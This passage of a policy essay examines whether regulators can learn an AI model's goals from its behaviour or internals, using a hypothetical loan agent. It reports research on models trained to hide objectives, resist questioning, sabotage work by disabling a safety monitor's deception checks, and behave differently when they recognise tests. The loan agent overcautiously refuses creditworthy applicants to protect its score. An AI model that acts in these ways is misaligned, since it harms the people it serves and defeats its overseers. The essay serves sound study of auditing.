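| AI Act, Article 13 | Outputs in general | The organisation using the system | Left open | Law, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision | The person affected | Left open | Law, in practice from December 2027 |
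| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | A decision | The people affected | Left open | Law |
| AI Action Plan (US), 2025 | A mechanism | Defence and other high-stakes users | Left open | Funding priority |
| AI Forge, interpretability | Mechanisms, and an agent's goals during a task | Operators and investigators | Internals and behaviour | Funding |
| AI Forge, control | A disposition | Operators | Mainly behaviour | Funding |
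| UK research agenda and Alignment Project | Dispositions and the mechanisms behind them | Researchers and the AI Security Institute | Internals and behaviour | Research and funding |
| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities and dispositions | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Mainly behaviour and written reasoning; internals "as appropriate" | Voluntary code supporting a law |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Whatever the Commission is evaluating | The Commission | Behaviour, and internals on request | Law |
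| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risks, including a model evading control | The state and the public | The developer's choice | Law |

Some of these entries are debatable. In NIST's principles, Phillips and colleagues write that their focus "is not algorithmic methods or computations themselves", although they mention a system's "process", which might sound like a mechanism. They organise the principles around the people who receive explanations, and trace the demand for explanations partly to legal duties, citing the GDPR and the US Fair Credit Reporting Act.

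None of the explanation laws specifies what kind of evidence to use. In practice the evidence will usually be behavioural, because the common tools work from inputs and outputs. Raconteur's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes two of these tools, SHAP and LIME, as becoming standard in companies that have to explain automated decisions.

The Action Plan fits better under "a mechanism" because it begins with the model's "inner workings", though it could also count as being about decisions, since it illustrates the problem with a single unexplained output. It also raises the concern that models are hard to predict, which is close to a concern about dispositions, but its interpretability section does not mention goals.

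California's law covers the risk of a model evading its developer's control, but developers choose how to test for it. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers also file a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months. The state therefore learns more than the public, but what it learns about a model's tendencies depends on what the developer tested for.

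### The Code's ten propensities

Samwald and colleagues describe propensities as a model's "inclinations or tendencies" to show certain behaviours or patterns. Their annex lists ten, which fall into four rough groups:

- **Aims:** misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; and "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking".
- **Treatment of people:** using capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive; and "lawlessness", meaning a lack of reasonable regard for legal duties or for other people's legally protected interests.
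- **Errors:** hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources; discriminatory bias; and unreliable performance.
- **Dealings with other AI systems:** "colluding"; and poor coordination or conflict.

Only the first group is clearly about motivation. A model can invent a source or discriminate against someone without aiming to do either. The drafters put quotation marks around "goal-pursuing", "power-seeking" and "colluding", perhaps because they were wary of attributing human intentions to a model. But they put none around "resistance to goal modification", and a model can only resist a change to its goals if it has goals. The word "motivation" appears in the chapter only in connection with malicious people who might misuse a model.

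The drafters were similarly careful with deception, which they defined as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition includes behaviours that serve goals that involve evading oversight, such as underperforming in a test. A tester can therefore find deception without proving that the model intended it, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute is asking whether researchers can detect the intention.

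The Code's definition is easier to apply, but testers may still need to know what caused a decision. If our agent refuses applicants to protect its score but truthfully cites their high debts, they form a false belief about why they were refused. A tester can't tell that the belief is false without knowing the real reason.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) called the annex's lists of capabilities and propensities the best he had seen. He runs SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on managing AI risks. He also warned that models' awareness of their situation could "drastically undermine" the value of evaluations. This is a particular problem for propensities, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

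Propensities are also optional when signatories decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, which they must do before releasing it. For four specified risks, they use measurable tiers that they must define by the model's capabilities and "may additionally" define by its propensities. One of the four is loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues themselves link to misalignment, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. A developer could base its tiers for this risk on a model's ability to evade oversight, without considering whether it tends to do so.

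There is a good argument for starting with capabilities. A model that cannot evade oversight is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies, whereas a developer that relies on good tendencies has to be right about them. This argument becomes less reassuring as models become more capable, because the safety of a model that can evade oversight depends on whether it would do so and on the safeguards around it.

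Each signatory must send the AI Office a high-level description of the model's propensities and a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and how it should rank them. Officials can therefore compare the intended behavior with the reported propensities. But the developer does not have to support its report with evidence from the model's internals, and the annex does not present explanation as a way to discover a model's propensities.

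### Goals and intent in AI Forge

DARPA comes closest to connecting goals with interpretability in its challenge on agents, which covers both "goal formation" and the reconstruction of an agent's internal state.

An agent sets most of these goals while working on a task. Our loan agent might decide to check an applicant's credit record before scoring her, and a good tool would show when the agent adopted that goal and what it did next. Even a tool that did this perfectly could miss a lasting tendency to protect the performance score, which might never appear as a step in any plan. "Internal state" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the agent's notes and plans or its activations.

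DARPA discusses what can go wrong with goals in more detail under the control thrust. It attributes many AI failures to "failures of intent", but it is referring to human intent. One cause it gives is a training objective that fails to capture what people want. Our bank made a similar mistake when it penalised unpaid loans but not wrongful refusals.

Another cause is "goal misgeneralization", which DARPA describes as a learned capability that works in training and then fails in a new situation. Researchers generally use the term for a more troubling case, in which the capability still works but the model uses it to pursue the wrong goal. Our agent would have this problem if it correctly judged that self-employed people could afford the loan and refused them anyway, whereas misjudging what they can afford would be a failure of capability. DARPA's description doesn't clearly separate these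 two faults, which need different remedies.

DARPA is clearer in a separate control challenge, which concerns misalignment in which "the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". Here the goals belong to the agent and come from training. But DARPA mentions them as a reason not to trust an agent, and does not ask researchers to identify them. Elsewhere under control, it wants evaluators to probe for "deception and goal drift" through adversarial testing, which produces behavioural evidence, though it expects the results to form part of a wider safety case that also includes interpretability.

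### Where officials connect goals with internals

Frontier AI rules broadly treat a model's goals and propensities as risks, assess them mainly by behaviour, and seldom connect them with the model's internals. The explanation laws and NIST's guidance do not address goals that a model acquired in training.

S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, counts "scheming behavior" as an adverse AI incident. As introduced, the bill defines this as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its human designers or operators. FedScoop reports that a new Energy Department programme would examine advanced systems and collect data on such incidents. Yet the bill defines AI as technology that works towards "human-defined objectives", which largely leaves out objectives a system has picked up on its own.

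The clearest counterexample is research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which treats deception and self-preservation as tendencies, is investigating probes as a way to detect deception, and funds work on whether such detectors can be trusted. DARPA's research challenge on agents is a weaker counterexample because it is ambiguous about goals and internal state.

The EU has two partial exceptions. The Code's provision on access to activations covers evaluations of propensities as well as capabilities, so an evaluator who needed activations to assess power-seeking would have grounds to ask for them. Article 92 allows the Commission to examine a model's internals. But an evaluator could use either provision to study something else, such as a model's knowledge of dangerous chemicals, and neither requires anyone to look for a model's goals.

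### What could each party learn about the loan agent?

Under the GDPR or American credit law, our applicant could learn that her debts and missed payment counted against her. Suppose the agent would have approved her if unpaid loans had not lowered its score. She could then argue that this penalty was part of the real reason for the refusal and should be disclosed, because European law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". A court might disagree, since the penalty affected every applicant. The bank also could not disclose the effect unless it knew about it.

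The bank is entitled to little information about the agent. If it bought the whole agent from another company, Article 13 of the AI Act would entitle it to instructions for interpreting the agent's output. If it only rented the language model, the developer would send its detailed report on the model's propensities to the AI Office, and the bank might see a published summary. The bank could learn more by running its own tests, which it can do without anyone's permission.

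A loan officer who supervises the agent is the civilian equivalent of the operator DARPA has in mind. If AI Forge succeeds, she might have a tool that shows how the agent formed its goals and warns her when it departs from the bank's instructions. With it, she would learn more about the agent's aims than the applicant would under any explanation law. But she has no right to such a tool, including under NIST's guidance.

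Regulators can learn the most, but none of them sees everything. A data protection authority can examine information that the bank withholds from the applicant as a trade secret. The AI Office can read the report on the underlying model and demand its weights. But the chapter by Samwald and colleagues covers models, not AI systems, although developers must consider how other software might use a model. The agent's tendency might appear only when the bank combines the model with its performance score, and the developer may never have tested anything similar. Regulators in California would probably not be told, because overcautious lending is not a catastrophic risk.

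### Is there a definite motivation to find?

All of this assumes that a model has goals definite enough to discover. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. In their example, a mouse heading for some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its path through the maze fits all three. Our agent's refusals likewise fit the goals of protecting its score, avoiding unpaid loans, and avoiding the bank's disapproval.

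Inspecting a model's internals may not settle what its goals are. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. A goal can also depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse that knows only that it is looking for something yellow may be looking for cheese, and nothing in its head would reveal this.

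They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a probe to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks did differ in what they had learned to do, and someone could probably have found out which task a network had learned by giving it a few examples to sort. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from having a motivation.

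We can guess that an animal wants to eat or to escape, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* points out that we have no such starting point for a language model. We must infer its beliefs and goals together. Our agent may have refused the applicant because it believed she would default, or because it cared too much about its score. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict its behaviour equally well, and there may be no "ground truth" about which is correct.

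Some of the sharpest criticism comes from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the apes to make the signs they hoped to see. They object that many experiments give a model two conflicting goals and then describe its choice in sinister terms. A model may waver in the same way, without causing alarm, when it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better.

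Our loan agent is in a similar position. The bank told it to approve people who could afford the repayments, but also gave it a score that rewards caution. Summerfield and colleagues would want to rule out that the agent is just responding to mixed instructions before anyone attributed a motive to it. They also compare models to actors, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. A model's behavior in one role may not predict its behavior in another.

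### Defining a disposition by what it predicts

The best reply is that a regulator does not need a hidden object called a motivation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a common philosophical view on which wanting something is having the right dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. Interpretationists hold a related view, that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that on this view even very simple creatures can have such attitudes without being conscious.

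People already describe AI agents in terms of goals. *Math for AI safety (2026)* gives the example of an agent that books the wrong flight, after which even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of agents picked up their goal, breaking into the site, from another agent rather than from a person. Talking about goals is useful in such cases, although the same paper treats a precise definition of "goal" as unfinished work.

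On this approach, two descriptions of a motivation differ if they predict different behaviour. Our agent's refusals fell from 62 to 31 in 100 when unpaid loans no longer lowered its score. It may have been protecting its score, or it may have been reading the penalty as a clue to what the bank wanted. To test this, the bank could keep the penalty but tell the agent plainly that it would rather have a few more unpaid loans than turn away people who would repay. If refusals fell to around 31, the agent had probably been reading the penalty as a clue, but if they stayed near 62, it could fairly be described as protecting its score. If no realistic test could separate two descriptions, the bank would have little reason to care which was right.

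Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, have turned this idea into a method of measurement. More of a capability usually helps, but both too much and too little of a tendency can cause failure. A reckless loan agent approves people who will default, while a timid one refuses people who will repay. Each test question therefore has a band of acceptable levels, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. If θ is the agent's level of caution, its chance of making the right decision is

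P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number *a* sets how sharply performance falls at the edges of the band, and *A* scales the result so that the best possible chance is 1.

Suppose an applicant can comfortably afford her loan, and the band for approving her runs from −2 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more caution. With the paper's standard settings, an agent approves her about 95% of the time at a caution level of 0, about 55% at 1, and about 14% at 2. The bank could use the agent's decisions on many such cases to infer the caution level that best explains them.

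Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on six families of language models. A propensity estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining propensities with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards each propensity. The results therefore show that a propensity can carry over from one task to another while a model plays one role, but not what the same model would do in a different role, which was the point of the comparison with actors.

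The same group and others have since produced a larger set of tests, partly in response to the EU Code. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is less loaded. Their tests cover 28 propensities, taken mostly from human psychology, such as risk aversion, conscientiousness and the need for power. None corresponds directly to collusion or resistance to goal modification, which are both in the Code.

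"Power-seeking" is also ambiguous. Psychologists distinguish a need for personal influence from a belief that status and control are worth having, and Romero and colleagues include both because researchers who study people do not treat them as interchangeable. No one yet knows whether the distinction holds for AI. Their questions also need more work. When a second language model judged which levels of a propensity would lead to the right answer, its range matched the intended one exactly for only 30.5% of the questions, though it was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. That was a check of the questions, and the paper does not report the propensities of any AI system.

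The reply is strong enough to justify the Code's vocabulary, because regulators can sensibly ask about a model's propensities without first settling whether it really wants anything. But a disposition also covers untested circumstances, including those in which a model is sure that nobody is watching. And although a disposition is defined by behaviour, the evidence for it need not all be behavioural. Fragility, for example, means that a glass would break if dropped, but an engineer can establish this by examining the material.

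Researchers have begun to combine evidence from AI agents' behaviour with evidence from their internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* describes a navigation task in which researchers decoded an agent's plans and its picture of its surroundings from the model's internals. They could then judge its moves against both the real map and what it apparently believed. This matters because an agent that takes a wrong turn may still be pursuing its goal, but with a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

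## Can inspection reveal what a model is aiming at, and should it be compulsory?

Researchers can sometimes find a goal inside a model when others have put it there. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered an objective that their colleagues had trained a model to hide. There is much less evidence that they can find a goal nobody planted. In a larger set of tests in 2026, the most successful methods used only the model's inputs and outputs. A law requiring developers to trace circuits or run probes would therefore be premature. There is a stronger case for giving outside evaluators the access that a developer's own testers already use.

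### The hidden-objective experiment

Early in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, a second model that grades responses during training. They wrote documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses that recommend films or include unnecessary decimal places. They then trained the language model to exploit these quirks and conceal that it was doing so. The fault they trained into the model resembles the one we suspect in our loan agent.

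Four teams tried to discover the model's objective without being told what it was. Three could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only chat with the model, as a customer would, and failed. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

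The winning teams also had the training data, which included the documents about the quirks, so the result does not show how much access to the model's internals contributed. Searching that data by meaning worked so well that Marks later saw it as a reason to think interpretability was somewhat less important than he had believed.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the experiment's model using Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Their model also exploited five quirks that they had left out when training it how to respond, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. After they trained it to resist questioning, it almost never confessed, even to a questioner who already knew the secret.

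They then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into units. One unit was active when the model cited a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or urged people to vote, and also when it processed the documents about the quirks. But in the original Llama model, the same unit responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning might have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether the unit would have led a team to the answer.

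### Why an unplanted goal would be harder to find

People playing an auditing game have good reason to expect something to find and can keep looking until they find it, while someone auditing a real model has to decide when to stop. The players can also check their answer with the people who trained the model, but if our bank's auditors concluded that the loan agent was protecting its score, nobody could tell them whether they were right.

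Planting a goal by training on documents that state it in words may also make it unusually easy to recognise inside the model. A tendency that emerged by accident during training could be spread over many mechanisms or appear only in unusual circumstances. But the researchers had trained the model to hide the planted goal, which in that respect made it harder to find than many real goals would be.

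Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI auditors equipped with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor solved it 13% of the time. The auditors tended to fixate on an early guess, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were both key to solving the puzzle. Anthropic acknowledges that its researchers had used this puzzle while developing the auditors, which could have inflated the results, and that planted behaviours may not represent those in real models.

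### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A single puzzle cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

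| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper AI writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's answers, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by a separate automated tester | 30.9% |
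| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Only the last of these tools requires access to internals, and it made the auditor worse. Other white-box tools did better on some models. On models trained on documents and given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations, and they often hurt the auditor's performance where the training against confessing was stronger.

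This may explain why interpretability looked so useful in the original game. Anthropic's hidden-objective model was also trained on documents, and white-box tools helped most on models trained that way.

The comparison has a limitation that favours black-box tools. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool could produce good evidence, the auditor sometimes barely used it or could not separate the useful output from the noise. A skilled person or a stronger AI auditor might get more out of the same activations, but a regulator has to judge a method by what the available auditors can do with it.

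Testing a model's behaviour can be enough to reveal its aims when it makes no effort to hide them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur changed the monitor's deception checks to return nothing. Given two hours for all five models and about 2,100 automated test conversations with each, a researcher classified every model correctly without examining its internals.

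The automated tester's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations from the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured the evidence. Treutlein and colleagues caution that they did not train the saboteurs to conceal anything or to recognise tests, so the exercise doesn't show that the same audit would catch a model that does either.

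### What developers looked for inside models in 2026

Developers have begun to examine the internals of frontier models before release, mostly to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed internal signs of recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and that some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common.

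For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used probes and a tool that turns activations into sentences. In 6.5% of cases, these methods found signs that the model recognized a test without mentioning it, whereas it openly mentioned a test in only 0.8%. With another tool that describes activations in words, Anthropic found signs of unmentioned recognition 16% of the time. The 6.5% and 16% figures come from different methods, so the gap between them does not show that recognition increased. The sentences these tools produce are also explanations, and may not describe the activations accurately.

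This is probably the best evidence that inspection adds something to a real assessment, because someone reading the model's written reasoning would have missed most of the cases. But the researchers knew what they were looking for and could create examples by writing prompts that did or did not look like tests. Nobody can create comparable examples of a goal they have not thought of. Knowing that a model recognises a test also doesn't reveal what it would do if it didn't recognise the test, although suppressing the recognition gives some indication.

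### Google DeepMind's disappointing results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders but gave them lower priority in March 2025. Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post on the forum LessWrong. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder against, so they asked whether autoencoders could do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

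The task was to detect harmful requests, including those hidden inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The detectors were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. Some detectors were ordinary linear probes, which can use all the activations at one point in the network, while others could use only one or a few autoencoder units.

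The linear probe was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar examples, and the autoencoder detectors did worse. The team had hoped the detectors would do better on these examples, because a probe that can use all the activations might rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The autoencoders' one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, which the team corrected before the comparison. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also identify such flaws. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that they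 recovered only 9% of those features.

Marks objected that detecting harmful requests was the wrong test. Where researchers have plenty of labelled examples, a probe trained on them should do well, and even a perfect autoencoder might not beat it. He expects interpretability to be most valuable where such examples are hard to get. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguishes a model telling people what it thinks is correct from one telling them what they already believe.

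Our loan agent presents the same difficulty, since the bank has no refusals labelled "made to protect the score". Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise if researchers put as much effort into creating examples as into interpretability. The bank could try to create examples by training copies of the agent with and without the fault, but the fault in those examples would be planted.

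DeepMind's results count against one way of finding a model's concepts without knowing them in advance, which is a serious setback for anyone looking for an unknown goal. But they don't weaken the case for access to internals, because the linear probe that performed best in the comparison reads activations. The team suggested using such probes to monitor frontier models with little compute.

### What a clean result would leave out

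Suppose auditors report that they found no mechanism for protecting the performance score in our loan agent. Barez and colleagues give several reasons not to treat such a finding as proof of safety:

- **Coverage.** The auditors may have examined only 30% of the agent's computation, and the mechanism may be in the rest.
- **Stand-ins.** Autoencoders and many circuit-tracing tools build a simpler copy of part of the model. The copy may reach the same result by a different route, so a mechanism could be missing from the copy but present in the agent.
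- **Silent failure.** A probe or an intervention can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without producing any error message.
- **Cost.** Training one kind of tool for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of computing on specialised chips, even for a model of 9 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.
- **Evasion.** Capable models might learn to represent information in ways that the auditors' tools miss.

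They recommend that auditors state exactly what they examined. "We found no such mechanism among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores" is a much weaker claim than "there is no such mechanism", but auditors could support it.

Recent work on neurons could make some of these problems easier. In 2025 Amodei described the vast majority of a language model's neurons as an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. But Nick Cammarata's estimates from October 2026 suggest that most have one main meaning, and Arora and colleagues have traced circuits directly through neurons. If auditors can trace circuits this way reliably, they may not need an autoencoder, which would save money and avoid relying on a stand-in for the model.

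Better labels would not solve the coverage problem. Barez and colleagues warn that components with harmless descriptions can still contribute to deception. An auditor could label every neuron in the loan agent correctly and still miss that a group of them responds to the penalty for unpaid loans.

### From a research finding to an audit

A research team can choose a behaviour that its tools handle well, but an auditor has to answer someone else's question in terms that person can use. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes eight requirements for doing this, from defining what counts as safe to checking that a repair has worked.

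At our bank, lending experts would first define the property to check, perhaps that the penalty for unpaid loans must never cause the agent to refuse someone who can afford to repay. Technical auditors would find the relevant circuits and alter them to confirm that they affect the agent's decisions. They would then explain the result in terms of debts, income and penalties, and estimate how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers. If the bank corrected a fault, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and had not, for example, made the agent worse at spotting fraud.

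According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. Auditors cannot yet find the relevant circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate what they find into the terms used in lending or medicine faithfully and with measured coverage. Without that translation, lending experts cannot tell whether the auditors tested the property the experts had defined.

Auditors would also need agreed standards for judging each other's findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two peer-reviewed studies of how small networks learn a type of algebra. The studies proposed conflicting mechanisms, and a third study concluded that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. If experts can disagree about a small network with a precisely defined task, a bank is unlikely to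 be able to settle a dispute between two audits of its agent.

Even a routine choice of measurement can change the answer. In activation patching, a common test, researchers copy one component's activations from one run of a model into another and see how much the output changes. Suppose copying component A's activations raises the agent's chance of refusing one applicant from 50% to 70%, and copying component B's raises its chance of refusing another from 0.5% to 5%. A matters more if the auditors measure the change in probability (20 percentage points against 4.5), but B matters more if they measure the change in the gap between the model's raw scores for "refuse" and "approve" (about 2.35 against 0.85). Both calculations are correct, so auditors who had not agreed on a measure in advance could pick whichever suited them.

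Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors should, at a minimum, run their method on a randomised model to confirm that it stops finding the pattern, test their explanation on new and altered inputs, report failures as well as successes, and support causal claims with interventions. They also want a public platform where researchers can post replications and criticisms at any time, and a way to trace which earlier findings each claim depends on.

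They do not offer a finished standard, and they warn against relying on one before people have tested it in practice. A regulator that required a mechanistic audit today would have no settled way to tell a good audit from a bad one.

### Amodei: disclose the tests, but leave the method open

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei compared the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such scans to become reliable within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He wanted more companies and academics to join the research. He also supported export controls on chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China could give interpretability researchers time to catch up with advances in AI capabilities.

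He opposed making the scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices instead, including how they use interpretability before release, so that companies could learn from each other and outsiders could see which ones behaved more responsibly.

By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for compulsory third-party testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Qualified testers would check for four risks, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. He did not list interpretability among the requirements, and would still leave the choice of method open.

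His reason for not naming a method has held up well. The AuditBench results suggest that a law written around autoencoders or honesty steering would have required the wrong tools. His optimism looks less justified. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and published test results are still far from that. Anthropic is also a leader in this research and hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it, so a rule that rewards companies for disclosing such work would suit it.

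### Hendrycks and Hiscott: the research programme is misguided

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published the best-known reply to Amodei a few weeks after his essay. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, but a usable explanation may have to fit into a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The summary loses the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

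Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those components explained less when the task's format changed slightly. They conclude that funders should scale the research down and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

The argument about size is strong against anyone who hopes to explain a whole model, but auditors can ask a much narrower question. They don't have to explain how the agent reads English to find out whether the penalty for unpaid loans causes refusals. Marks makes the related point that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete versions should be useful already. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because an accurate account of the agent's usual refusals could miss the mechanism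 behind the one in 10,000 that it makes to protect its score.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to study model internals, but they prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Like circuit tracing, this requires white-box access. Barez and colleagues include it in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

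Representation engineering, the preferred method, also has a mixed record. Barez and colleagues report that the patterns it finds often work less well on slightly different tasks. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model. If a poor record is a reason to cut funding for circuits research, it should also count against representation engineering, though perhaps less heavily because that approach is newer and takes fewer resources to try.

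### Apollo Research: outside evaluators need white-box access

Apollo Research's argument, written with the organisation AVERI, starts from the fact that models often recognise tests. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that this always affects the results of a black-box test, and makes three recommendations:

1. Evaluators should get the model's raw chain of thought, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it.
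2. If a developer suppresses a model's signs of recognising a test during its own assessments, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.
3. More generally, outsiders should get the access that the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

An experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI illustrates the need for more access than ordinary customers have. When the researchers deleted passages in which the model o3 reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers edited the model's written reasoning, which an ordinary customer could not have done, but they did not alter its activations.

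Access to a model's internals can also help with more familiar problems, such as bias. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes audits in which researchers change how a model internally represents a concept and observe the effect on its decisions. At our bank, they might alter the agent's representation of an applicant's gender without changing the application form. The method often found substantial bias where the comparison black-box test found little. A different black-box test then supported the finding, which makes it more credible but also suggests that better outside testing could have caught the bias.

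Apollo Research claims that training changes what a model writes more easily than it suppresses evidence in the model's activations. That may be true of current models, but Barez and colleagues expect that capable models could learn to hide from inspection as well. Apollo would also benefit from the rules it proposes, since its business is evaluating models. AuditBench shows that evaluators with access to a model's activations sometimes do no better than those who only chat with it.

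The recommendation of equal access does not depend on these points. If a developer tells the public that its model is safe partly because of what it found inside, an outsider needs similar access to check the claim. Granting that access would be fair even if the method turned out to be poor, because the outsider might show that it is. Controlled test environments could largely address the companies' security objection.

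However, the proposal could discourage the research it depends on, because a developer that never looks inside its models would not have to give outsiders equivalent access. Apollo's minimum list of access would reduce this problem if it applied regardless of what the developer did internally. Apollo suggests that the EU could set such a minimum by clarifying what "state of the art" access means, and that the US government could require it when buying AI for high-stakes work.

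### Could a simpler model avoid the problem?

Cynthia Rudin's answer is to avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use ones that people can read directly.

Our bank could follow this advice by having a language model extract the debts, income and missed payments from an applicant's documents, and using a published table of points to decide the loan. The applicant could contest a wrong entry, and an auditor could read the whole decision rule in a few minutes. The table cannot learn to protect a performance score. The bank might still choose points that lead it to refuse too many people, but anyone could see this by applying the table to past applications. The language model could misread a document, but staff can check the extracted figures against the original.

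This is a good answer for many lending decisions, and it makes the bank's choice of a language model agent look hard to defend. It helps much less with a model that writes software or answers questions on any subject, because nobody knows how to do either with a table of points. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in a picture, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

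As a compromise, some researchers are trying to train networks that are easier to inspect. Barez and colleagues survey several approaches, such as forcing most of a model's weights to be zero so that there are fewer connections to trace. Such a model would still need an audit, but the audit would be easier. Developers will have little commercial reason to switch until these models can match frontier models at a similar cost.

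### Where they disagree on fact, and where on policy

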